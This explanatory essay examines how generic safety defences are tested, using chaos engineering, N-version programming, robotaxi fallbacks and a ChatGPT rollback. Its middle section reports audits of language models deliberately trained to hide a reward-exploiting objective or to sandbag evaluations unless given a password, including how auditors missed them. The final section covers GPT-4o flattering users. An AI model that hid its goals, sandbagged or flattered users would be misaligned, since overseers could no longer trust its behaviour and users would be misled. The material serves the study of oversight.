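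The engineers describe these findings without counting them, and do not compare outages before and after the practice began. Their account is good evidence that chaos engineering finds weaknesses, but not that it makes outages rarer by any particular amount. A study they cite gives the practice some indirect support, tracing 92 per cent of catastrophic system failures to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors. Error-handling code seldom runs in ordinary use, so it makes sense to force it to run.

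The practice also missed a failure. Engineers made one service return errors, and the rest of the system coped. In a later incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them. The tool could produce only one type of error at each point, and the incident involved a different type. The experiment supported the claim that Netflix copes when the service returns errors, which is much narrower than the claim that Netflix copes when the service fails.

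Chaos Monkey picks servers at random, but people decided what kind of fault it causes. For other experiments, engineers draw on past outages and their own judgement. The automated platform ranks possible experiments and runs only those it rates as safe. For example, it will not make a service fail if the service has no fallback, or if its failure is already known to hurt customers. This protects customers but removes many of the most harmful failures from the sample, so the share of experiments that Netflix passes would overstate how well it copes with failures in general.

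### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Random inputs can also test the independence premise. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority is very rarely wrong. By the mid-1980s engineers had put pairs of separately written programs into the flap controls of an Airbus airliner and into Swedish railway signals.

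In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. They counted a version as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

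Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a blog about software engineering data. Eight programs failed together on two inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. The Californian program failed on fewer than 1 input in 1,000 overall, so fewer than one shared failure would be expected if the two had failed independently.

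The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds numbers. Several missed one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work separately.

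Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming, and some of his former students objected that the experiment had tested careless classroom work instead of their method. They thought the problem was too small and 200 acceptance tests were too few, and said the researchers had not documented how they kept the programmers apart. In their own experiment, six teams had each used a different programming language. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

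In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that counting identical faults is a mistake, because a vote goes wrong when versions fail on the same input, and in their data quite different faults often caused this. They found no sign that the Los Angeles team had tested for independence. They also argue that the team's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the versions were bound to be similar.

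A later project led by NASA supports them. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues report that 60 programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions, which again did not fail independently. Knight co-wrote that report, but so did John Kelly, who according to the reply was one of the former students who had criticised the first experiment.

Mark Joseph's objection is stronger. He pointed out that Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure even when the wrong answers differed, although a voter could notice the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has still failed, which is true of a missile interceptor. In the Swedish railway system, however, the signals turn red when the two programs disagree, and a stopped train is usually safe. Disagreement between versions is therefore a useful alarm when the system has a safe state to fall back on, but it can't reveal a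 mistake that all the versions share.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which write and correct software by themselves. They used 69 combinations of agent, AI model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against about 115 expected. The most common mistake, made by versions from different agents and in different languages, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

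All three experiments allow a comparison of single versions with groups of three that vote.

| Experiment | Versions | Average failures per million inputs, one version | Three versions voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 | 27 | 700 | 40 | about 18 times |
| NASA project | 20 | 6,000 | 200 | 30 times |
| AI coding agents, 2026 | 48 | 387 | 131 | 3 times |

Voting helped every time. But an engineer who assumed that the students' versions failed independently would have calculated from their individual failure rates that groups of three would fail about once per million inputs. They actually failed 40 times per million.

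Ron and colleagues conclude that voting among AI-written programs is a useful engineering strategy, but their average does not show how the gain arose. Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed, so 10,296 of the 17,296 possible groups of three contained at least two perfect programs and their majority was always correct. The 5,452 groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs each. Voting protected users from isolated errors, including those of one version that failed 10,469 times, but not from the mistake that many versions shared.

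These experiments also suggest that an outside examiner with training similar to the designer's may overlook the same hazards, even if the two have never met.

### Searching for a flaw that somebody else planted

In a blind audit, one group plants a flaw in a system and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The AI company Anthropic did this with a language model in 2025 and published the results as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. During training, a second program called a reward model scores a language model's answers. Anthropic's researchers trained their model to pursue whatever reward models mistakenly score highly, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model.

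Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. They searched the data, tried prompts that might make the model reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The fourth team could only question the model, and did not find the objective.

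This suggests that access matters, but only one team had restricted access, and another team might have done better with it. All four teams looked for the same flaw, so three successes in four attempts do not mean that such teams would find three-quarters of hidden flaws. The exercise also included no sound models, so it could not measure how often teams would raise false alarms.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during an evaluation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team trained two models to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The team also trained three harmless decoys with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, varying prompts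 and applying detectors to the models' internal activity. They accused all three decoys and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so they classified one of the five models correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

The auditors' methods had mostly worked in an earlier trial, in which the other team made little effort to defeat them. An audit's success rate therefore depends on how hard the people planting the flaws try to hide them. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few for any statistical guarantee.

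The researchers did find a promising generic defence. Training on a single correct answer to an evaluation question restored every sandbagging model's full performance. An evaluator could do this to all models without knowing which were sandbagging. It was less useful for detecting sandbagging, because it sometimes improved the harmless models too. The researchers also warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons may be harder to correct than one that someone has locked with a password.

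Researchers have since replaced the human auditors with AI systems, which can repeat an audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only talk to the model, and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which generates many varied prompts.

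Liu and Yang (2026) reported a much higher success rate in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of models that predict death or disability after a stroke, and mixed these with eight clean models. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump in predicted risk, for example at a certain age. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only ask each model for predictions, audited every model three times. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed copies, or 96 per cent.

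It also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60 per cent failed the test they had set in advance. Most of those that failed described real but small jumps, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A hospital would have to check every report before acting on it.

### What a success rate covers

The 69 successes in 72 runs look like stronger evidence than they are. The three audits of a model always agreed with each other, so the experiment really contained 24 separate results, of which 23 were successes. Liu and Yang allow for this with a formula for the effective sample size,

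effective number of results = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of runs, *m* the number of runs per model and *ρ* the correlation between them. With 72 runs, three per model and a correlation of 1, the answer is 24. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate then runs from 80 to 99 per cent. If every run had counted separately, it would have started at 88 per cent.

Even the wider interval applies only to flaws like those in the sample. Liu and Yang planted three kinds of flaw, and the auditor had to report problems in a form that provided for the same three kinds. The prompt did not mention planted flaws, but the form was a hint. The researchers also wrote a conventional program to search for the three kinds they had planted, and it found all 24 flaws. Neither result is evidence of how well the auditor or the program would find other kinds of flaw.

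Let *s* be the success rate on failures that a test could have produced, and *w* the share of real failures that are of this sort. Nothing is known about the rest. The success rate on all real failures therefore lies between

*ws* and *ws* + (1 − *w*)

Suppose a defence copes with 96 per cent of the sampled failures, and 70 per cent of real failures are like them. It copes with somewhere between 67 and 97 per cent of all real failures. Thousands more tests of the same kind would make the 96 per cent figure more precise but would hardly narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 30 per cent of failures that are unlike the sampled ones.

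A company can estimate *w* from its own history. Netflix could list in January every type of fault its tool can inject, and count in December how many of the year's outages were of those types. If 18 of 30 were, *w* would be about 60 per cent. The missing directory entries would count among the other 12. The estimate would be rough, and the next year's outages might differ, but a safety case that gives it would be much more informative than one that gives only the pass rate.

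For the most critical systems, testers cannot even measure *s* well enough. The limit on catastrophic failures in an airliner's systems is about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level. They add that experiments cannot justify assuming that different versions of the software fail independently at such low failure rates, so engineers cannot solve the problem by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

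### Holding out a class of failures

Testers can get some evidence about how a defence handles new kinds of failure by hiding every case of a known kind from the engineers who build it. Suppose an online payment company has records of 500 faults in five classes. If testers set aside every fault in one class, the engineers have to build the defence without having seen anything like those faults. Setting aside 100 faults at random is not enough, because each will resemble others that the engineers have studied.

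The procedure has four steps:

1. People who will not build the defence sort the failures by mechanism and keep one class secret.
2. The engineers build and adjust the defence using the other classes, then stop changing it.
3. The testers score it once on the hidden class, and on normal operation to count false alarms.
4. Other engineers repeat the exercise with a different class hidden, and the company publishes every score.

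In an invented set of results, the company's defence switches to a backup when it detects error messages or slow replies.

| Hidden class | Faults contained in the classes the engineers knew | Faults contained in the hidden class |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed server | 97% | 94% |
| Slow replies | 96% | 81% |
| Expired security certificate | 97% | 90% |
| Server missing from the directory | 96% | 63% |
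| Wrong amounts in the records | 95% | 22% |
| Average | 96% | 70% |

The average in the last column is a fairer estimate of the defence's performance against a new kind of fault, but the lowest score may be more useful. A server that returns wrong amounts can do so quickly and without any error message, so it seldom enters a state that triggers the defence. The coverage premise is false for this class of fault, and the company has learned this before any customer did. This partly answers critics who call generic-defence arguments unfalsifiable, if the company says in advance what score would make it withdraw its claim.

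In *AuditBench*, for example, Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which covered six of the 14 behaviours and only the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. Among models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training, tools that examine a model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Among similar models with the tougher training, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 percentage points. Anyone who had tested only the first group would have concluded that the tools help.

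Holding out classes of failure gives limited evidence, because the sample consists of classes and there are usually few of them. Even if a defence passed on all five hidden classes, and the five had been drawn at random from every class that exists, the company could be 95 per cent confident only that it would pass on at least 55 per cent of classes. Nobody can draw them at random, because the list contains only classes that people already know. Experienced engineers may also guess that the testers have hidden a common failure, such as a server crash. Two classes with different names may share a mechanism, in which case hiding only one of them tests very little.

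A hidden class of failures can also be used for only one test, because engineers who have seen the result will adapt the defence to it. Sheshadri and colleagues note that human auditors likewise cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Replaying old incidents to a new monitoring system, as some AI developers do, has the same problem if those incidents guided the system's design.

Neither the engineers nor the testers choose the incidents that happen after a defence is finished, so testing against those incidents avoids most of these difficulties. The payment company could freeze a copy of its defence each January, collect the faults that other payment companies report during the year, and reproduce them on a test system in December. There would be few such faults, and companies tend to report them late or not at all. But some would probably belong to classes that were on nobody's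 list in January.

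## Robotaxis whose fallback caused harm

In two incidents in San Francisco, driverless taxis fell back on behavior that their designers had added for safety, under conditions the designers had not chosen. On 2 October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals across much of the city, and cars operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stood in the road while waiting for remote staff to respond.

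### Stopping as a safe state

Graceful degradation means falling back to reduced but safe operation instead of failing outright. A human driver whose windscreen cracks slows down and stops, but a driverless car has nobody to take over, so its software must bring it to a state where it is unlikely to hurt anyone. Engineers call this state a minimal-risk condition. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines it as a vehicle state that reduces the risk when the car cannot complete its trip. In practice, the car stops in its lane or pulls over to the kerb.

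Pulling over is a generic defence, because a car can do it without diagnosing why a sensor has gone blank. But it is safe only where a stationary car is safe. Koopman (2024), a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term "minimal risk" means only that the car has come to a stable stop, and that the risk need not be minimal. A car that stops on a tram line may have increased the risk. In May 2026 the drafters of new United Nations rules for driverless cars considered an amendment, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table.

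### Known and unknown scenarios

A car can cause harm even when nothing in it is broken. The older standard ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers cars that work as designed but whose design or sensors are not good enough for the situation. For example, a working camera may mistake a road sign for a vehicle, causing the car to brake hard. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes them as follows (the examples are invented):

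| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a working red light in clear weather | Area 2: low sun hides a red light, and the engineers know it |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd situation nobody considered, which the car would handle well | Area 3: an odd situation nobody considered, in which the car would do something dangerous |

Developers have to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. They can work through Area 2 one scenario at a time, as in any hazard-directed argument. For Area 3, they must show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is below a limit they have set in advance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard recommends exploring real roads and testing a fleet over a long period, and requires developers to keep monitoring the cars after release.

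One worked example is automatic emergency braking, which could cause a rear-end collision by braking for no reason. The developers divide the distance that all drivers cover in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If the result is one collision per 2 million kilometres, and false braking has to be rarer than that, they need about 6 million kilometres without a case of false braking to show it with 95 per cent confidence. The test counts false braking from any trigger, including those nobody has thought of, so the claim covers unlisted causes and a few bad drives could disprove it.

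Test driving is limited as evidence of safety because developers calculate the distance required for each hazardous behaviour they have already identified, such as unintended braking. A long drive may reveal a behaviour that nobody had listed, but only if it is common enough to turn up. The distances also become impractical for driverless cars. About one person dies per 80 million vehicle miles on American roads, so a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars have a lower death rate, and it might have to start again after a major software change. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the proposed ways of reducing the driving and found shortcomings in all of them, and no alternative that could fully replace road tests.

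### Aurora's five claims

Since nobody can drive far enough to settle whether a car is safe, companies also argue from its design and how they run the business. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, has published the top four levels of its safety case framework. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. In the January 2023 version, five claims support it.

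| Claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe during nominal operation |
| Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe in the presence of faults and failures |
| Continuously improving | The company evaluates all identified safety issues that pose an unreasonable risk, and resolves them |
| Resilient | It is acceptably safe in case of reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events |
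| Trustworthy | The self-driving enterprise is trustworthy |

The fail-safe and resilient claims come closest to a generic-defence argument, because neither names a specific hazard. But the fail-safe claim applies only when something has failed, and a car can cause harm when nothing has. The resilient claim covers misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable", but it doesn't specify whether an unavoidable event must be foreseeable too. The third claim covers only identified issues. None of the claims about the vehicle would therefore cover an unforeseen situation in which every part works, unless that situation counted as an unavoidable event or as nominal operation.

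The framework is also only an outline of a safety case, so it shows what Aurora intends to demonstrate but not whether it has done so. At each major milestone, Aurora decides which claims are relevant and gathers evidence for them, such as test results, audits and peer reviews. One of the smaller claims is that the company uses safety performance indicators to monitor safety. Aurora accepts that some risk will always remain.

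Regulators have taken the same approach. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, built around a safety case (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must also have their safety management audited and report how their vehicles perform after release (UN News, 2026).

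### The Cruise crash

The best account of the Cruise crash comes from a report that the company commissioned and filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main part, on what the company told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Koopman combined their findings into a single timeline.

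At about 9.29 p.m. a woman stepped into a crossing at the junction of 5th and Market Streets against a "Do Not Walk" signal. A Nissan with a human driver and, in the next lane, a Cruise car with nobody inside had just got a green light and were accelerating towards the crossing.

| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crossing. The car's software predicts that she will be out of its lane in time, and the car keeps accelerating |
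| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 miles an hour |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane. Braking at this moment would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The software commands the car to steer and brake |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles an hour, and the software classes the collision as a side impact |
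| 1.8 | The car stops with her underneath, and a twentieth of a second later starts to pull over |
| within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect and see that the car is already moving |
| 5.8 | Her legs make a wheel slip, which puts the software into a degraded mode |
| 8.8 | The car comes to a final stop |

According to Carrier Management's (2024) summary of Exponent's analysis, three errors led the car to move again. The software had the wrong location for the woman, the wrong point of impact on the car, and the wrong position for the car itself. Pulling over is sensible after a light knock on the side, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard to others, but in this case the car dragged a badly injured woman along the road at up to 7.7 miles an hour. A camera on the left of the car had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software never identified them. Exponent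 accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and looked before driving on.

Two other defences worked better, and both responded to simple physical signs instead of relying on a correct diagnosis of the collision, as the harmful one did. The car braked because something occupied the road ahead, although the software could no longer classify it as a pedestrian. After the wheel slipped, the degraded mode stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A fallback that needs a correct diagnosis will work for the accidents its designers had in mind but may make others worse.

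Cruise had a reason to want its cars out of the way. According to Smart Cities Dive, stranded cars had drawn complaints almost from the start of its service in summer 2022. Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design, which is plausible, although he offers no direct evidence. He argues that the car should have waited briefly for a person to check the scene, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) repeats the point. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, so the wait could have been short.

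People inside Cruise used the terms "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the software should have tracked the woman after the Nissan hit her. Few engineers would have listed that exact sequence, but a company that relies on a fallback for unlisted situations can't excuse the fallback's failure because the situation was unlisted. Collisions sometimes leave people under cars, and designers could have planned for that without predicting how the person got there.

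### The recall and the permits

Cruise's handling of the crash did the company more damage than the crash did. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. When Cruise's representatives met federal and state regulators that day, they relied on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud. A poor internet connection probably kept the regulators from seeing the video properly. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars. The department wrote in its order that Cruise had failed to disclose a manoeuvre that "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

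On 2 November Cruise reported the dragging to the federal road safety agency, along with a recall of 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would stay put after certain collisions. On 1 December the Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be penalised for giving incomplete information. The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

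The evidence has gaps. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors, interviewed no regulators and left the assessment of the cars' safety to others. Stanford CIS (2024) criticised the heavy redaction of Exponent's analysis. Koopman used the same documents and had to assume that the redacted passages would not contradict the visible ones. Still, there is little reason to doubt the timings and the length of the drag, because they come from the car's data and are unfavourable to the company.

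A recall can protect other pedestrians only if the company and its regulators respond to the first injury. Cruise kept its fleet running after the crash, which its chief executive called an "extremely rare event". Cars with the same fallback could carry passengers in San Francisco for three weeks, until the state suspended the permit.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars were designed to request human help when uncertain, which is close to what Koopman had recommended for Cruise. They treat a dark traffic signal as an all-way stop and sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars, according to a Reuters story in funkyweird's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025).

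On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) described videos in which some Waymo cars stopped before junctions with their hazard lights blinking and others stopped in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve around them. Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city, though it was not clear how many were on the road. It paused its service that evening.

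Three days later, Waymo said that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that the outage had caused "a concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. It said the backlog delayed the answers and, in some cases, added to the congestion. eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes the company blaming the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dead signals. Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

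Waymo had an interest in stressing the 7,000 successes, but its account is credible on the main point because the company admits that its own safety check was part of the problem. To judge how well the cars performed, a regulator would also need to know how many waited, where, and for how long.

The power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars need a connection to reach remote staff, so the outage that led them to request help could also prevent them from getting it. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, as when a flood disabled nearly all the backup generators at Fukushima. In its statement, Waymo blamed the backlog rather than lost connections, so it is unclear how much the network failures contributed.

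### How remote help becomes saturated

An invented example shows how quickly remote staff can fall behind in a power cut. Suppose 10 staff look after 400 cars and need one minute for each request, so they can answer 10 a minute. On an ordinary day each car drives for four hours between requests, and the fleet sends fewer than two a minute. In a power cut each car reaches a dark traffic signal every two minutes and asks for confirmation at one in five of them, so it drives for only 10 minutes between requests. If no car had to wait for a free staff member, the fleet would send about 36 requests a minute.

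A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once the cars together send 10 requests a minute, the most the staff can answer. With 400 cars, each one then gets an answer every 40 minutes. It drives for 10 of those minutes and waits for 30, so about 300 cars are stationary at any moment.

More generally, if *c* staff each take time *s* to answer a request and a car drives for time *T* between requests, the staff can keep up with at most

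*N* = *c*(*T* + *s*) / *s* cars.

On an ordinary day the limit is 10 × 241, or 2,410 cars. In the power cut it is 10 × 11, or 110. A company that had watched its staff only on ordinary days could believe that it had room for six times as many cars, when it already had nearly four times too many for a power cut. (Delays begin somewhat below the limit, because requests arrive unevenly.)

Doubling the staff to 20 would still leave about 200 cars stopped. If each car requested help only once an hour, the original 10 staff could keep up. Waymo chose to reduce requests. It updated its software to recognise a large power cut, so that cars can cross dark junctions "more decisively" or pull over without overwhelming the remote staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis* (2025). The drawback is that the software makes more decisions without a human check. Whether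 this leads to more collisions at dark junctions will depend on how often those checks had been catching mistakes.

### Tests for the two premises

The premise that the fallback causes no new harm failed in the Cruise crash. A developer can test this premise before a crash by giving the software a wrong diagnosis. Testers could put a dummy under a car, make the collision system report a side impact, and see whether the car moves. The car passes if it stays still until a person, or a sensor that does not depend on the collision system, confirms that nobody is underneath. They would repeat the test with other false reports, such as a wrong position on the map. Because the testers choose the mistake directly, they don't have to foresee the events that might lead to it, such as a Nissan throwing a pedestrian into the next lane.

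The result will depend on the situation, since each fallback is dangerous somewhere.

| Fallback | Useful when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Somebody may be under or just in front of the car | The car blocks a fire engine or stands on a railway crossing |
| Pull over | A stationary car would be in the way of fast traffic | The software is wrong about what is beside or beneath the car |
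| Wait for remote staff | One car meets something unusual | Many cars ask at once, or the network is down |

The independence premise failed in the power cut, and tests of one car at a time would have missed this. Waymo had planned for dark signals, and its cars handled thousands of them. Under ISO 21448, a single dark signal was a known scenario that looked safe. A city full of them was hazardous because too many cars needed the same few remote assistants at once. The standard covers remote assistance, but its analysis is limited to the behaviour of one vehicle. Fleet operators therefore need a separate test, such as simulating a city where every signal and the mobile network fail together and counting the cars still blocking the road after ten minutes.

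Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman's view that regulators should require some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake. He and Missy Cummings, another engineering professor, also want regulators to require extra permits once a fleet passes a certain size. The formula supports this, since a fallback that works for 100 cars can fail for 400 of the same cars. A permit could state the fleet size for which the operator has shown that remote help would keep up in a city-wide emergency.

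The two incidents suggest when a robotaxi should wait for a person. Collisions usually happen to one car at a time, so requiring a car to wait for a person after every serious collision adds little to the queue. Traffic signals that have gone dark can affect every car in a district within minutes, so cars need to handle them on their own. An earthquake would make this division harder to maintain, because it could cause many collisions and cut the network at the same time.

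### What crash rates show

The strongest evidence in favour of these cars, fallbacks included, is their overall safety record. A study published in 2025 compared 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo's own employees did the analysis, and the serious-injury figure rests on very few crashes, but the differences are too large to explain easily by chance or by the choice of benchmark.

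These miles include every occasion on which a car stopped, pulled over or asked for help. If the fallbacks often caused serious injuries, that would show up in the total. The total doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the fallbacks and how much to obeying speed limits and having no drunk drivers. To find out, researchers would have to count the harm per fallback and compare it with what would have happened without one. Crash rates also leave out harm that involves no collision, such as when a stationary car delays an ambulance.

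Mileage is weak evidence about rare hazards that nobody has listed. The woman in the Cruise crash was the first pedestrian the company's cars had injured in more than five million miles. Even if the cars injured a pedestrian once every five million miles on average, they would have had a 37 per cent chance of driving that far without injuring one. A clean record would also have been almost no evidence of what the cars did after running somebody over, because they had hardly ever done so.

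Events that affect a whole fleet are even harder to learn about from mileage. If a fleet drives 100 million miles and encounters only one city-wide power cut, those miles provide one observation of how the fleet handles such an event, however many cars and junctions were involved. Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 dark signals during the blackout of 20 December 2025. Those crossings are good evidence that a single car can cross a dark junction, but the blackout is only one observation of how the fleet handles a city-wide power cut.

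## Staged release and rollback of GPT-4o

A company that runs its product on its own computers can limit the damage from a bad update through staged deployment, which means releasing it to gradually larger groups of users, and rollback, which means returning to the earlier version when problems appear. Both are generic defences, because engineers can stop a release or restore the old version before they know what is wrong with the new one. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter its users. The old version was back within about five days, but it had some of the same fault.

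### How a staged release works

Software engineers often use a canary release, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes as gradually exposing more users to a new version while automatic checks compare its behaviour with preset limits. If the new version exceeds a limit, for example because alerts about leaked data suddenly rise, the checks trigger a rollback.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which uses embodied AI agents such as robots as its case study, adds a shadow deployment before staged release. The new version receives the same live input as the old one, but only the old one acts, so engineers can compare the two without exposing anyone to the new version's mistakes. After activation, the monitoring system can let the upgrade continue, restrict it, refer it to a person or roll it back.

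OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages and gave outside developers access to GPT-3 and GPT-4 only through an API. According to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), it did so partly to reduce misuse. The API also lets the company withdraw a model, because users never receive a copy of it.

### The update of April 2025

GPT-4o became available in ChatGPT in May 2024. By the time OpenAI explained the failure of the April 2025 update, it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. In its first post on the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. Its second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the details.

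In one stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model learns to favour high-scoring answers. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including a new signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. The updated chatbot flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

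Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who chatted with the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

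Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Four of them said users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone found it too eager to validate people and keep conversations going, and set up an internal channel to discuss the problem.

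| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring and complaints, staff agree that the behaviour is unacceptable |
| Late that night | They change the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | They begin a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

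Users noticed the flattery immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

The A/B test was a staged release, and the update passed because its flattery improved the scores. Users who enjoy flattery give it a thumbs-up and come back the next day. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. Netflix tracks the number of videos started, which falls when something breaks. OpenAI's measures rose with this fault, so they could not have triggered a rollback.

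### Time to detect, decide and act

For a rollback, the response time in the recoverability condition consists of the time to decide and the time to act:

*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> < *t*<sub>h</sub>

where *t*<sub>h</sub> is still the time before lasting harm. For the April update, detection took about three days from the start of the release, the decision took hours and the rollback took about a day. Five days is quick enough for a chatbot that irritates people. But staff had raised concerns before the release, so most of those five days were avoidable. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when the numbers look good.

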